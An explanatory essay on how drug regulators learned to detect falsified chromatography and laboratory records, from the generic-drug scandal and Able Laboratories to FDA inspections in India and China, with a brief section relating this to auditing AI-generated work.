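# How drug regulators learned to detect falsified digital records, and what this suggests for auditing AI-generated work

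## Drug testing records, inspections and the meaning of falsification

Drug regulators rely largely on a company's own records to decide whether it may sell a medicine and whether its factory may go on making it. Nobody can tell how much active ingredient a tablet holds by looking at it. A laboratory at the factory measures that, and an inspector who visits months later sees only what the analysts wrote down or their computers stored. If someone has falsified those records, a bad batch can look exactly like a good one. Inspectors long searched for falsification on paper, and since 2005 they have learned to search for it in the computers that run laboratory instruments. Their experience is relevant to the newer problem of checking documents, code and research that AI systems produce.

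Regulators aim to protect data integrity, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines in *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) as the completeness, consistency and accuracy of data, from a record's creation to its disposal. Under the usual test, known as ALCOA, a record should be attributable to a particular person, legible, contemporaneous (made when the work was done), original or a true copy, and accurate. A longer version, ALCOA+, also requires records to be complete, consistent, enduring and available.

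### From sample to release

To test a batch of tablets, a worker draws a sample and sends it to the quality control laboratory. An analyst there grinds up some of the tablets, dissolves a weighed portion and injects the solution into a high-performance liquid chromatograph (HPLC). This instrument pushes the solution through a packed column, and the components emerge at different times. A detector at the far end produces a trace with a peak for each component. The more drug the solution contains, the larger the area under the drug's peak. Software measures that area and compares it with the peak from a reference standard of known strength to calculate how much drug the tablets contain. If the result is 98.6 percent of the amount on the label and the approved limits are 90 to 110 percent, the sample passes.

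The 98.6 is a calculated result. The raw data are the weighings and the original trace, which can't be interpreted without context, or metadata. FDA gives the example of the number 23, which is meaningless without a unit such as "mg". Metadata also include the time of the test, the analyst's user name, the identity of the instrument and the audit trail. The audit trail is a computer-generated, time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted a record and what the earlier value was. This log is important because an HPLC record is what FDA calls dynamic, meaning that an analyst can redraw the baseline under a peak and reprocess the data, which changes the size of the peak. A printout is static, so it shows one version of the calculation but not how many came before it.

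The analyst then signs for the test, and a second person checks the data, calculations and procedure and also signs. The Spectroscopy article *How Complete Are Your Data* calls this the classic "four eyes principle". Finally, a department called the quality unit must independently review the production and testing records and approve or reject the batch.

Suppose the result had been 87. That is out of specification, and the company may not simply test again and keep the better number. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), it must investigate thoroughly, in writing, and include any other batches that the same fault may have affected. It may set the 87 aside only with a documented scientific reason, and even then, according to FDA, the 87 stays in the file that goes to the quality unit. Because the investigation takes time and the batch may end up as waste, a laboratory under pressure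 to release stock has an obvious reason to wish the 87 had never appeared.

### Inspections and sanctions

These procedures are part of good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legal standards for making and testing medicines. Under US law, a drug counts as "adulterated" if its maker breached these standards, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. An inspector who finds unreliable records can therefore establish a violation without finding a defective drug.

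*Drug Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes three main kinds of inspection by FDA investigators. Preapproval inspections take place before FDA approves a new brand-name or generic drug. They are the most directly concerned with falsification, because one purpose is to verify that the data in the company's application are accurate and authentic. Surveillance inspections cover plants whose drugs are already on the market and focus on systems used for all of a plant's products, such as laboratory controls. FDA chooses these plants using a model that ranks them by risk. For-cause inspections follow a specific trigger, such as a complaint or an earlier FDA action against the plant.

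FDA cannot inspect every drug plant every year. In fiscal year 2019 it had about 4,200 plants on its list and carried out about 1,700 inspections. In 2023, when it had fewer experienced investigators, it carried out 1,065, of which 621 were abroad. By then, more than half of the registered plants were outside the United States, with the largest numbers in India and China.

National agencies in the European Union and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in Britain inspect factories and their records against similar standards. FDA has agreements with European regulators that let each side use the other's inspection reports. GAO notes that since March 2020 FDA has also recognised European inspections of plants in third countries such as India and China. In *Data Integrity Risk Management for Life Sciences Companies*, Bass and Gaskin (2020) warn their fellow lawyers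 that a bad inspection in one country can damage a client's standing with regulators in others.

When FDA investigators see conditions that in their judgment may break the law, they list them on a Form 483 and give it to the company at the end of the inspection. The form is not a final finding. The company doesn't have to reply, but draft guidance from FDA (2026) recommends doing so within 15 business days, and the agency will not ordinarily delay a warning letter to consider a later reply. Officials meanwhile classify the inspection as no action indicated, voluntary action indicated or, most seriously, official action indicated. According to *Data Integrity* (Sklamberg, 2018), a lawyer's briefing for Indian drug makers, the share of inspections in the most serious class in 2016 was 5 percent for both the United States and the European Union, 14 percent for India and 21 percent for China.

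After a Form 483, FDA may escalate to a warning letter, a published notice that it considers the company to be in significant violation. If the violation concerns data, the letter typically calls for an investigation of every affected record, interviews with current and former employees, an assessment of the risk to patients and a plan to fix the problems. For a foreign plant, the next step may be an import alert, which lets FDA detain the plant's products at the border without examining them. According to Sklamberg, when FDA considers an import alert over data, it looks at whether it is dealing with negligence or fraud, how far the problem has spread and how management has behaved. FDA can also seize stock, seek a court injunction or refer a case for prosecution. Bass and Gaskin add that FDA may skip steps, because no law entitles a company to a warning letter before a prosecution.

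### Falsification, concealment, carelessness and error

The record for the batch with the 98.6 result can be flawed in several ways. An analyst may transpose two digits and write 89.6, which is an honest error. Another may jot the figure on a scrap of paper and copy it into the notebook the next day. This is careless recording, because the number may be right but nobody can now verify it. A third gets 87, prepares fresh samples until one gives 95, and reports only the 95. This is concealment, even though every number in the report comes from a genuine measurement. A fourth types in 98.6 without running a test.

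FDA distinguished between these cases in a proposed rule, *Reporting Information Regarding Falsification of Data* (2010), which would have required study sponsors to report suspected falsifiers. The definition, as reproduced in Policy & Medicine's *FDA Proposed Rule on Falsification of Data* (2010), covered anyone who creates, alters, records or omits data in such a way that the data do not represent what occurred. It excluded typing errors and transposed numbers. The agency later withdrew the proposal, but its definition is still useful. Because it includes omission, the analyst who hides the 87 is a falsifier, as is the one who invents the 98.6. Both act with intent, unlike the analyst who transposed the digits.

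It is hard to tell from a record whether someone intended to deceive. Sklamberg quotes a warning letter about a supervisor who photocopied a blank out-of-specification form and transcribed the information onto it because, he said, he had made mistakes on the original. That may have been true, but a supervisor who wanted to get rid of an unwelcome entry could have done the same thing and given the same explanation. FDA rejected the company's argument that the form was not an official document until it entered the quality assurance system. To deal with such cases, the agency insists that companies keep the spoiled original, along with a written reason for replacing it.

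### The position before 2005

Three events between 1989 and 1997 fixed the law on false and selective records.

The first was a scandal over generic drugs, which peaked in 1989. A House subcommittee had begun investigating the industry in July 1988. By July 1991, according to FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), investigators had found that four FDA employees had taken illegal gratuities from generic companies and that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications. Swit (2017), a lawyer who advises companies on FDA matters, lists the "Dyazide switch" and the "Maxzide switch" among the origins of the policy that followed. A generic company must show in a bioequivalence study that its copy produces the same blood levels as the brand-name drug. In a switch, the company secretly submitted the brand-name drug in place of its copy,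 so the study compared the brand-name drug with itself.

FDA's response, in force from September 1991, became known as the Application Integrity Policy. If a pattern of wrongful acts raises a significant question about a company's data, the agency stops scientific review of the affected applications until it is satisfied that the data are reliable. It expects the company to remove the people involved and hire outside consultants for an internal review, and it publishes the company's name. Several commenters on the draft wanted FDA to prove intent first. The agency refused in *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), because data can also be unreliable "due to sloppiness and inadvertent errors". It also made the policy broad because every company that had paid off FDA employees had also submitted fraudulent data, and in most cases where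 investigators found fraud or discrepancies in one application, they later found them in others.

Two years later, in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, Judge Alfred Wolin of the US District Court for the District of New Jersey ruled on how far a laboratory may go in repeating a test. FDA had sought an injunction against Barr, a generic drug manufacturer. The government argued that any single out-of-specification result meant a failed batch, while Barr argued that a batch failed only once further testing had confirmed the result. Wolin accepted neither position. He held that a retest may be the right way to deal with an analyst's mistake, but only after the analyst and a supervisor have checked the notebook, the calculations and the instrument and recorded their review in writing. The company also can't keep retesting until it gets a passing result. It must set a stopping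 point in advance and reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory at that point.

When the laboratory tested ten tablets from one of Barr's batches of aspirin with codeine, one held only 64.8 percent of the intended codeine, below the 75 percent minimum the rules allowed for any tablet. Barr tested fifty more, all of which passed, and released the batch. Wolin ordered a recall. He was also wary of averages because they can hide failures. Readings of 89, 89 and 92 average 90, which meets a lower limit of 90 even though two of the three readings fail. FDA managers sent a summary of the ruling to the agency's district offices and worked it into a revised guide for inspecting laboratories, as the trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported in *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*. Because the ruling obliged companies to investigate unexplained failures, it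 also gave them a reason to hide those failures.

The third event was Part 11 of FDA's regulations, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), which sets out when the agency will treat an electronic record as equivalent to paper. The system must keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail of every operator action that creates, modifies or deletes a record, and a change may not obscure the earlier entry. Companies must let FDA review and copy the audit trail. Each electronic signature must belong to one person. FDA later said in guidance that it would not enforce some of these requirements, but the rule stayed in effect.

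In principle, inspectors had what they needed by the end of the 1990s. They could act on unreliable data without proving intent, they had a court ruling against selective retesting, and they had a right to see the computer's own log. But many kept reading printouts until the 2005 case of Able Laboratories, a generic drug manufacturer in New Jersey.

### AI-generated work and AI audits

AI-generated work means documents, code, analyses or research results that an AI system has largely produced and that other people rely on. In an AI audit, someone other than the producer examines whether the evidence supports the claims made in such work or about an AI system. Like a drug inspector holding a printout, the auditor often has a finished result and little to show how it was produced. Falsification is an awkward word here because it implies intent, and it is far from settled when an AI system can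 be said to have any. FDA's 1991 test, whether anyone can safely rely on the data, avoids that difficulty. But drug inspectors had the test and the legal powers to go with it for more than a decade before they had the skill to apply it to a laboratory computer. How do inspectors acquire a new forensic skill, and can the people who will have to audit AI-generated work acquire theirs the same way?

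## How a laboratory computer records a falsified result

An inspector looking for falsified results in a laboratory computer has to know how a chromatograph produces a percentage from a ground-up tablet. An analyst can interfere at almost every step, and most kinds of interference leave some mark in the computer's files.

### From peak to percentage

An analyst loads vials of solution into a tray and types in what each vial contains and how much powder went into it. For each injection, the instrument draws a tiny amount of liquid from a vial and sends it into the column. While only solvent passes the detector, the signal stays nearly flat, at a level called the baseline. To measure the drug's peak, the software marks where the peak begins and ends, draws a line between those points and calculates the area between the line and the curve. Chemists call this integration. Stored settings, called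 the processing method, determine where the line goes.

A short calculation turns the area into a percentage. In this toy example, with invented figures, each tablet should contain 100 mg of drug and weighs 400 mg on average. The analyst weighs out 400 mg of powder from crushed tablets and dissolves it. A standard solution, with 100 mg of pure drug in the same volume, gives a peak area of 1,000,000. The sample gives 870,000. The software then calculates:

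> Result = (sample area ÷ standard area) × (standard weight ÷ sample weight) × (average tablet weight ÷ labelled amount) × 100
>
> = (870,000 ÷ 1,000,000) × (100 ÷ 400) × (400 ÷ 100) × 100 = 87 percent

If the lower limit is 90 percent, the sample fails. Suppose the analyst then changes the recorded sample weight from 400 mg to 370 mg. The solution and the peak are the same, but the 87 mg of drug now seems to come from less powder, so the result rises to 94.1 percent. Even 386 mg would have been enough to pass, and that change of only 3.5 percent could look like ordinary variation between weighings.

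### Making a failing result pass

Staff at Able Laboratories used this trick and several others. According to the Form 483 that FDA (2005) issued to the company, analysts and supervisors replaced failing results with passing ones by changing sample weights and processing methods, substituting vials, and cutting and pasting chromatograms (the traces the instrument produces).

An analyst testing one batch of a painkiller containing propoxyphene and acetaminophen kept changing the sample weight until the result passed. The original result was 89.9 percent, and the reported result was 95.9 percent. If the analyst changed only the weight, the final false weight was about 6 percent below the true one. The laboratory notebook did not include the original weight.

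An analyst can change a peak's measured area by redrawing the baseline beneath it. Lowering the baseline increases the area, and raising the baseline reduces it. The analyst can do this by hand for one peak or change the processing method so that the software does it for many. At Able, an analyst tried different processing methods on a batch of acetaminophen and codeine tablets until the batch passed a test of how much the codeine content varied from tablet to tablet. The calculated variation fell from 8.3 to 5.5 percent, below the 6.0 percent limit given in LCGC Europe's *How Able Are You?* (2007).

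Analysts sometimes have good reason to adjust a baseline, particularly for the small, ragged peaks of impurities. R.D. McDowall, the British consultant on laboratory computing who wrote the LCGC Europe article, thinks they should rarely need to when measuring the main ingredient with a properly tested method. If they do, the method itself may be out of control. He wants laboratories to have a written procedure setting out where analysts may and may not redraw a baseline. His later article *Able Laboratories Fraud Case* (2025) reports that a quarter of FDA's data integrity citations between 2005 and 2017 involved peak integration.

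An analyst can also leave the first result alone and re-inject, which means running the same solution again, or a fresh one, and reporting whichever result passes. According to LCGC Europe, Able's laboratory began by reinterpreting the existing trace. If the result still failed, it analysed the same sample again, and if that failed too, it took a new sample. Judge Wolin had ruled against this practice in the Barr case twelve years earlier.

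Substituting a vial is harder to detect. The analyst puts a solution from a good batch, or some of the reference standard, in the tray position that belongs to the failing sample. The injection, peak and calculation are genuine, but the label is false. Someone can do much the same on paper by copying a good chromatogram and putting another sample's heading on it. In a second batch of the propoxyphene painkiller, two tablets had released 72.8 and 73.2 percent of their drug in a test with a minimum of 80 percent. Able reported 98.5 and 96.9 percent. FDA's investigators found that the headings on the printouts had been cut and pasted so that a reviewer would see every injection in the right order.

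The largest change to a single tablet's dissolution result was for atenolol, a heart drug. In a dissolution test, the laboratory stirs tablets in fluid and measures how much drug has come out after a set time. Able was checking whether its tablets had deteriorated after three months in storage. One tablet released 30.9 percent of its drug, but the company reported 102.8 percent. The true result was far below the minimum, which FDA's Form 483 and McDowall's 2007 article give as 85 percent. His 2025 article gives 90 percent, which looks like a mistake.

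The investigators did not record how 30.9 became 102.8. No believable baseline could more than triple a peak, so someone probably ran another sample or used another trace. The 30.9 may itself have been wrong, perhaps because of a faulty injection. An investigation might have settled this, but Able did not do one.

Able also made failing results pass by lowering them, which a reviewer looking only for suspiciously high numbers would have missed. Its extended-release tablets of methylphenidate, a drug for attention deficit disorder, were meant to release the drug slowly. Three tablets released 48 to 49 percent in the first hour, which was too fast, and Able reported 42 to 43 percent. In stored suppositories, two unknown impurities measured 0.44 and 0.56 percent against a limit of 0.2, and Able reported a highest value of 0.14.

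### What the computer keeps

Every one of these first results was still in Able's computer. The laboratory used Empower, a chromatography data system made by Waters, which controls the instruments and stores their data. It never overwrote a result. As LCGC Europe explains, if an analyst processed the same data file three times, the database held three separate results, each with its own identifier and a matching entry in an audit trail. For the toy example above, an audit trail might look like this:

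| Time | User | Action | Old value | New value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | analyst1 | Entered sample weight | none | 400 mg | 87.0% |
| 14:31 | analyst1 | Changed sample weight | 400 mg | 390 mg | 89.2% |
| 14:33 | analyst1 | Changed sample weight | 390 mg | 370 mg | 94.1% |

The last line alone could be the correction of a typing error. The three lines together are hard to explain that way, because an analyst who had misread the balance would have no reason to try 390 first and would not stop at the first passing weight.

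Other kinds of interference leave different traces. Changing the processing method produces a new result from an old data file. Repeating an injection creates an extra, timestamped data file that the report omits. Pasting in a chromatogram leaves a printout that doesn't match the file it supposedly came from. An inspector can compare the paper records with the database and look for results that appear in only one. McDowall points out that if the system had saved only the final result, the inspectors would have had to rebuild the original processing method and run the data through it again.

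### The Able Laboratories case

Able's business depended on winning approvals. Its net sales rose from about $54 million in 2002 to more than $103 million in 2004, according to the *Complaint* (2007) that the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), filed in an insider-trading case against a former Able executive. The company told investors that sales grew mainly because it had more products to sell. Its share price rose from single digits in 2002 to more than $25 in early May 2005.

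Prosecutors said the falsification began in about 1999. According to the Justice Department's *Information* against one of the managers, it was done to get drugs approved, hide failed tests from FDA and keep products on sale. In McDowall's blunter account, management's attitude was that every batch would pass or the analyst would lose the job. The court papers don't mention such a threat, but they describe orders from above. In late 2004, Shashikant Shah, the vice president in charge of quality, told a manager named Dilip Patel to have the methylphenidate dissolution results falsified, and Patel passed the order to a chemist.

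FDA inspected Able repeatedly during these years. McDowall writes that the company passed several preapproval inspections because inspectors concentrated on paper records, which looked adequate. According to the Federal Register's *Jyotin Parikh* (2012), in March 2003 the laboratory manager supervised false entries in chemists' notebooks and in the binders supporting an application for lithium carbonate tablets. FDA approved the tablets about a month later. Redica's *Able Laboratories Inc. [South Plainfield / United States of America]*, a page from a company that sells inspection data, lists 13 inspections of the site where Able had its laboratories. It also lists a Form 483 from 22 February 2005, ten weeks before the inspection that led to the company's collapse.

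False records also helped Able persuade FDA to let it drop a test. Before pressing powder into tablets, a manufacturer checks samples from different parts of the blender to make sure the drug is evenly mixed. In March 2004 Able asked FDA to let it stop these checks for its propoxyphene painkiller, and FDA agreed that September. FDA's investigators later found that Able had omitted the original failing results for twelve batches from the supporting data. One blender sample had contained 238.5 percent of the intended amount of propoxyphene.

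The inspection that uncovered all this began on 2 May 2005. Four investigators signed the resulting form, which lists 29 separate inspection days up to 1 July. McDowall attributes the visit to an employee's tip in both articles, but Able said it had identified the problem itself and reported it voluntarily (Pharmaceutical Online, 2005). The official documents don't mention an informant. However, investigators had already spent eleven days at the company when it announced on 19 May that an internal review had found departures from laboratory procedure, so Able is very unlikely to have made the discovery independently of the inspection. The tip remains the better explanation for the visit, though it rests on McDowall's account.

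The 19 May announcement halted all shipments, and the chief executive resigned the same day. Able's shares fell 75 percent. On 23 May the company stopped manufacturing and recalled its entire product line, a total of 3,184 batches.

The Form 483, issued on 6 July, contained twelve observations. The first was that the quality unit had released batches without reviewing the electronic data, had not reviewed the computer's audit trails and had not trained the chemists properly. Others covered incomplete laboratory records, failed results that nobody had investigated, and reports to FDA that contained only passing data. Able had also broken its own rule that a laboratory must set the number of retests before starting them, a rule that followed the principle in the Barr ruling.

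Able responded by offering to operate under a consent decree, a court-supervised agreement, as FDAnews' *Able Laboratories Offers Consent Decree to FDA* reported. But FDA wanted a new application for every product, and each review could take up to 18 months, according to BioWorld. Able had no income in the meantime and filed for bankruptcy on 18 July, as its *Original Disclosure Statement* (2006) confirms. It sold nearly all its assets in December.

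Able's recall came before FDA withdrew the company's approvals. The Federal Register's *Able Laboratories, Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of Ten Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (2005) records that FDA withdrew those ten approvals in August, at Able's own request. McDowall's 2025 account instead presents the recall as a result of FDA revoking the company's licences, and it places the bankruptcy in October.

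Six people from the quality control department pleaded guilty to conspiracy. In their plea agreements they described a "secret project", directed from the top of the company, that included forging notebook data to win approvals, according to Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings*. Shah, the most senior, had supervised as many as 100 employees. FDA's *Shashikant Shah* (2012) records that he oversaw the falsification of data for several products. The SEC alleged that he also made $909,000 by selling Able shares while he knew what was happening in the laboratory. McDowall reports that Shah went to prison for 18 months and that three of his subordinates got two years' probation and fines. In April 2012 FDA debarred all four for five years, which barred them from working in any capacity for a company with an approved or pending drug application.

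Patel's case took longer. McDowall writes that Patel first pleaded not guilty, but FDA's *Dilip Patel; Denial of Hearing; Final Debarment Order* (2018) records that he pleaded guilty in April 2007. He was sentenced to two years' probation and a $3,000 fine. Later, in 2012, while fighting debarment, he disputed conduct he had already admitted in court. FDA debarred him in September 2018, thirteen years after the inspection.

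### Why reviewers have to read the electronic record

At Able, the reported 102.8 matched the signed paperwork. The 30.9 was in an electronic file that the quality unit did not open. The laboratory ran what McDowall calls a hybrid system, in which the computer held the data but staff reviewed and signed paper, so a second reviewer could check every page and still approve a false result.

FDA's rules had required companies to keep audit trails since 1997, but its manufacturing regulations did not mention them. Those regulations did require a second person to review the original laboratory records for accuracy and completeness. McDowall argues that, starting with Able, FDA interpreted this old requirement to cover the electronic records, including their audit trails. He considers the first observation on Able's form the earliest citation for failing to review an audit trail.

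Able's Form 483 did not bind other companies, but FDA soon raised the same point more formally. In July 2006 it sent a warning letter to Concord Laboratories, in the same field office's territory, partly because Concord did not require anyone to review audit trails, as McDowall describes in R&D World. FDA later rewrote its instructions for preapproval inspections and trained its inspectors to look for manipulated data.

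Companies' own quality staff also had to adjust. Many were uneasy about auditing a computer and preferred signed printouts, according to LCGC Europe. Their reluctance was partly understandable, because the audit trails in many programs looked like gibberish to anyone who did not know the software well. Able's system was easier to audit than most, because a trained administrator could have set it to highlight every point where a person had intervened in an analysis. The quality unit could then have concentrated on those points.

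### What an audit trail cannot show

Able's computer held so much evidence partly because its audit trail came on at installation and nobody could turn it off. On other systems, an administrator may be able to disable logging, or analysts may be able to delete files, and an inspector may then find only a gap in the records where a test should be. A log also can't cover work done outside the system, such as on an unconnected instrument. Even inside the system, staff can hide a test under an uninformative name. Able ran what it called "special samples", for which it had no written procedure, and in one case used their results in place of the official test of a stored batch.

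At Concord, managers logged in with a shared password and analysts then worked in the same session. Any of them could change any method or record. The log in such a system still gives a time and a user name for every entry, but the name identifies a group of people. Individual passwords solve only part of this problem. When Patel told a chemist to falsify the methylphenidate results, changes would have appeared under the chemist's name, and the log could not have shown that the order came from Shah.

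The recorded time can also be false. An analyst who can reset the computer's clock can run a test today and give it last week's date, or repeat a failed test and make the second attempt look like the first. McDowall calls this "time travel" and lists it, along with the ability to delete records, among the problems in two FDA warning letters from March and April 2025. Laboratories can guard against it by preventing analysts from changing the clock, or by comparing the computer's times with another record, such as the instrument's own log.

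In other cases the entries are accurate but the reason given for them is false. Before and during a run, a laboratory injects a known solution to check that the instrument is working. If the check fails, the laboratory may discard the whole run. McDowall warns that an analyst who dislikes the sample results can alter the integration of the check injections so that they fail, then start again with a seemingly valid reason. Other analysts report an instrument fault that never occurred. A reviewer has to compare the integration of the check injections with that of the samples, and look in the instrument's log for evidence that someone found and repaired the reported fault.

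False inputs are the hardest to catch. An audit trail records changes to a value, so it can't show that the first value was false. If the analyst in the toy example had typed 370 mg at the start, the audit trail would contain a single line with a result of 94.1 percent and no changes. To discover the false weight, an inspector would need a separate record from the balance, showing 400 mg. The audit trail would also miss a substituted vial, because the computer records the vial under whatever label the analyst gave it.

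## What inspectors do at a laboratory computer

FDA investigators often have less than a week at a drug plant. In May 2015 they spent four days at Desano, a company in Shanghai whose laboratory had run about 8,400 unofficial tests between 2012 and 2014, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Nobody can study that many chromatograms in four days, so investigators have to decide which files to open and know what a suspicious one looks like.

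### Checking an application against the raw data

FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2026) contains the agency's instructions for inspecting plants named in a pending drug application. FDA revised them on 29 June 2026, and the new version took effect on 10 August. Under Objective 3, the data integrity audit, investigators compare what a company has told FDA about a drug with the raw data at the plant.

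Inspectors begin by choosing data sets, because FDA does not expect them to check every table in an application. They may concentrate on important studies from the drug's development or pick tables at random. The agency suggests looking at stability in storage, dissolution, variation in drug content between tablets, and impurities in the active ingredient. Many of Able's false results came from tests like these.

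Next, they compare the submitted figures with the original records. If the application gives a result of 98.6 percent, an investigator can ask for the chromatogram, the weighings and the analyst's notebook, and repeat the calculation. FDA uses the term factual integrity for original information that corresponds directly to what the company submitted. A chromatogram has factual integrity if calculating from its peak area gives the reported value. Able's dissolution result of 102.8 percent lacked it because the laboratory's original result was 30.9 percent.

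A number can match its source and still mislead, so FDA also asks about contextual integrity, meaning whether the surrounding records show every sample the laboratory tested and reveal no failures that the company left out. FDA's *Zhejiang Hisun Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd* (2015), a warning letter, describes a Chinese manufacturer of drug ingredients that could not meet this standard. According to the letter, the laboratory ran a set of tests with the audit trail switched off. Staff then deleted the results and threw away the chromatograms and balance printouts. On 8 February 2014 they switched the audit trail back on and repeated the analyses, and in March the company sent FDA the second set of results.

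The submitted results could have matched their chromatograms perfectly, but nobody could establish whether the first set had passed. RAPS reported that the company couldn't explain why someone had deleted that set. FDA had therefore found a clear failure of contextual integrity without seeing a failing result.

Switching off the audit trail had left a record in the software's metadata. Peter Baker, the FDA investigator at Hisun, found that someone had turned it off at 9:09 a.m. on 6 February and turned it on again at 8:54 a.m. two days later. Technicians had run 80 tests in between. The journalist Katherine Eban tells the story in *A prescription for disaster*, an article adapted from her book on the generic drug industry.

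### Missing injections and unexplained repeats

A chromatograph injects samples from a tray of vials in a set order, called a sequence. The list of injections should account for every vial, so an investigator can look for gaps in it. At Hisun, staff had deleted 17 of the 61 injections in one reported sequence. The investigator found the missing data in a backup folder.

The same list can reveal repeated tests. A sample may appear twice under slightly different names, or in another folder an hour before its official test. Redica Systems' *FDA Regulators Address Data Integrity and Lab Audit Trails* (2021) reports a conference discussion that year in which Sandra Boyd, an FDA official, said companies should check before releasing a product that each sample "was only injected one time" and that there were no test injections. Her colleague Quallyna Porte acknowledged that nobody could review every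 audit trail in a plant, and wanted companies to work out which ones mattered most and how often to review them.

Some of the evidence is outside the computer. FDA tells its investigators that missing batch records or unexplained losses of ingredients from stock may cast doubt on the data in an application. A plant that used more active ingredient than its reported batches needed may have made an unreported batch. FDA also tells investigators to compare the tablets used in a bioequivalence study with those the company kept in reserve. A difference in colour, shape or embossing could mean that the tablets were switched, as happened in the generic drug scandal of the 1980s. Investigators should consider whether the plant could have made the drug at all, or whether a "shadow factory" unknown to FDA was making it.

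When investigators find a discrepancy, they have to establish which employees were involved and what those employees did or failed to do. They also ask whether the company has corrected the problem and whether it left out data that belonged in the application. A user name in the audit trail helps, but the investigator usually needs to interview people, which is harder abroad. Baker (2025), who has left FDA and now runs a consulting firm, told a US Senate committee that the plant typically supplies the interpreter, often someone from its sales department. In his experience, the answers were incomplete and slanted towards what the investigator wanted to hear. At Hisun, the analyst who had produced the submitted data said that a former employee had switched off the audit trail.

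A single discrepancy may be a mistake, but if investigators see a pattern, FDA tells the lead investigator to consider extending the inspection to drugs from the same plant that are already on sale. Unreliable data for those drugs would cast doubt on everything the plant makes. FDA staff should then consider invoking the Application Integrity Policy, which can stop scientific review of a company's applications, or planning a for-cause inspection to determine the extent of the problem. Significant data problems in the original application are also grounds for recommending that FDA withhold approval.

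### From presented paper to the computer

Baker moved to India for FDA in 2012. He was an analytical chemist who was skilled with computers, and he was suspicious because he heard that companies there reported almost no rejected batches, although any normal factory has some. He told the Senate that FDA's inspections abroad had relied largely on trust. Plants knew the inspection date up to two months ahead, and investigators reviewed what the staff had prepared for them.

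In January 2013 Baker inspected a plant in Kalyani, in eastern India, where the German company Fresenius Kabi made ingredients for cancer drugs. The FDA's previous inspection, four years earlier, had produced one finding, about the paperwork for tracking samples. In Eban's account, Baker this time sat down at a laboratory computer and began opening files himself instead of asking the staff for data.

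He found the official test of a drug sample in the correct folder. In another folder, called "MISC.", he found what looked like earlier tests of the same sample, some run a day apart and some a month apart. Other early tests were in the correct folder but were labeled "DEMO". Some of the chromatographs were not connected to the plant's main server. Technicians had been running a sample unofficially to see how it would do, adjusting the test settings or the amount of solvent, and then running the official test. These preliminary runs are called trial injections.

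*FDA Cracks Down on Indian Manufacturers, Citing New FDASIA Authority* (Gaffney, 2013) describes the warning letter that followed. One employee repeatedly denied making any trial injections until the company admitted to them. The company also told investigators that every file went automatically to a central server, but the investigators found raw data in folders on the desktop. The plant had retested samples without recording why and had used only passing results to release batches. It had also blended a failing batch with a passing one and certified the mixture.

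Fresenius Kabi's senior managers in Germany appear not to have known. After its own investigation, the company told FDA that it couldn't trust any of the plant's data going back years. It stopped production, dismissed the plant's managers and recalled medicines made with the reblended ingredients.

Baker found all this after managers at the Kalyani plant had tried to get rid of evidence. According to the Justice Department's *Indian Cancer Drug Manufacturer to Pay $50 Million*, they had ordered employees to remove computers and paper records before the inspection and to delete incriminating spreadsheets. The Indian subsidiary later pleaded guilty to concealing and destroying records. Its staff evidently missed the trial injections or did not expect anyone to open those folders.

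Baker and a colleague carried out an inspection two months after Kalyani at a plant in Aurangabad, in western India, run by the Indian company Wockhardt. On the second day they caught an employee trying to smuggle out a rubbish bag full of documents. *Warning Letter to Wockhardt Details Extraordinary Failures, Efforts to Deceive FDA Inspectors* (Gaffney, 2013) reports that FDA found the plant had been using unofficial batch forms, which it could throw away without anyone missing them. About 75 lay torn in half in a waste area, and they showed that many batches had failed visual inspection because of glass, fibres or black particles. A manager said staff had used such forms once or twice. Employees said he required them and reviewed them himself, and he then admitted he had lied.

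That evidence was on paper, but in July 2013 FDA found similar evidence on computers at another Wockhardt plant, at Chikalthana. Analysts there had run trial injections for at least four products before the official tests, according to BioPharm International's *Wockhardt Receives FDA Warning Letter*. *In Second Warning Letter to Wockhardt, FDA Alleges Rampant and Familiar Quality Problems* (Gaffney, 2013) describes a batch that failed its trial and passed the official test soon afterwards. Wockhardt had deleted some of the trial data during an internal audit prompted by the March inspection. When investigators asked about access to the system, laboratory staff demonstrated that they could delete raw data files, according to FDAnews' *FDA Wants Wockhardt Management Audited in Quality Data Probe*.

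Eban gives two slightly different accounts of when Baker changed his methods. In the New York Times article *Americans Need Generic Drugs. But Can They Trust Them?* (2019), she writes that he overhauled his methods because of the deception at Wockhardt and other plants. But he had already searched the computers at Kalyani two months before Wockhardt. He probably tried the approach at Kalyani and made it his routine after Wockhardt. From then on he refused guided tours, went straight to the quality control laboratory and searched the computer system himself. Other investigators learned from him, and one FDA employee compared the effect to someone turning on the light in a dark room.

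### When a trial injection is a violation

Laboratories have innocent reasons to run an instrument before a test. Solvent has to flow through the column until the signal settles, and the analyst has to check that the equipment works. A company caught with extra injections can say they were part of this preparation. Desano told FDA that some of its 8,400 unofficial analyses came from investigations of out-of-specification results, and that it would assess them all.

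FDA guidance largely rules out the first of these excuses. In guidance added in August 2019, FDA said that injecting a sample to get an unofficial pass or fail is never appropriate (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Adds New Q&As to Lab Controls Section of CGMP Guidance*). Laboratories may not use material from a product batch to condition the column, and they must check the instrument with a properly qualified standard that does not come from the batch under test (*FDA's Answers to questions on GMP-compliant Chromatography in the Quality Control Laboratory*). An investigator who finds a product sample in a preparation run therefore doesn't have to prove why the analyst put it there.

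### How common was deception?

Baker inspected 38 plants in India over 27 months and found fraudulent or deceptive data at 29 of them. After moving to China in 2015, he found similar problems at 38 of 48. Eban's figures add up to 67 of 86 plants, or 78 percent.

Baker's sites were not a random sample, so the count does not show that four-fifths of Indian and Chinese drug plants were deceptive. The FDA often picks plants by risk or after a complaint, so those he visited may have been worse than average. The count may also include different degrees of wrongdoing.

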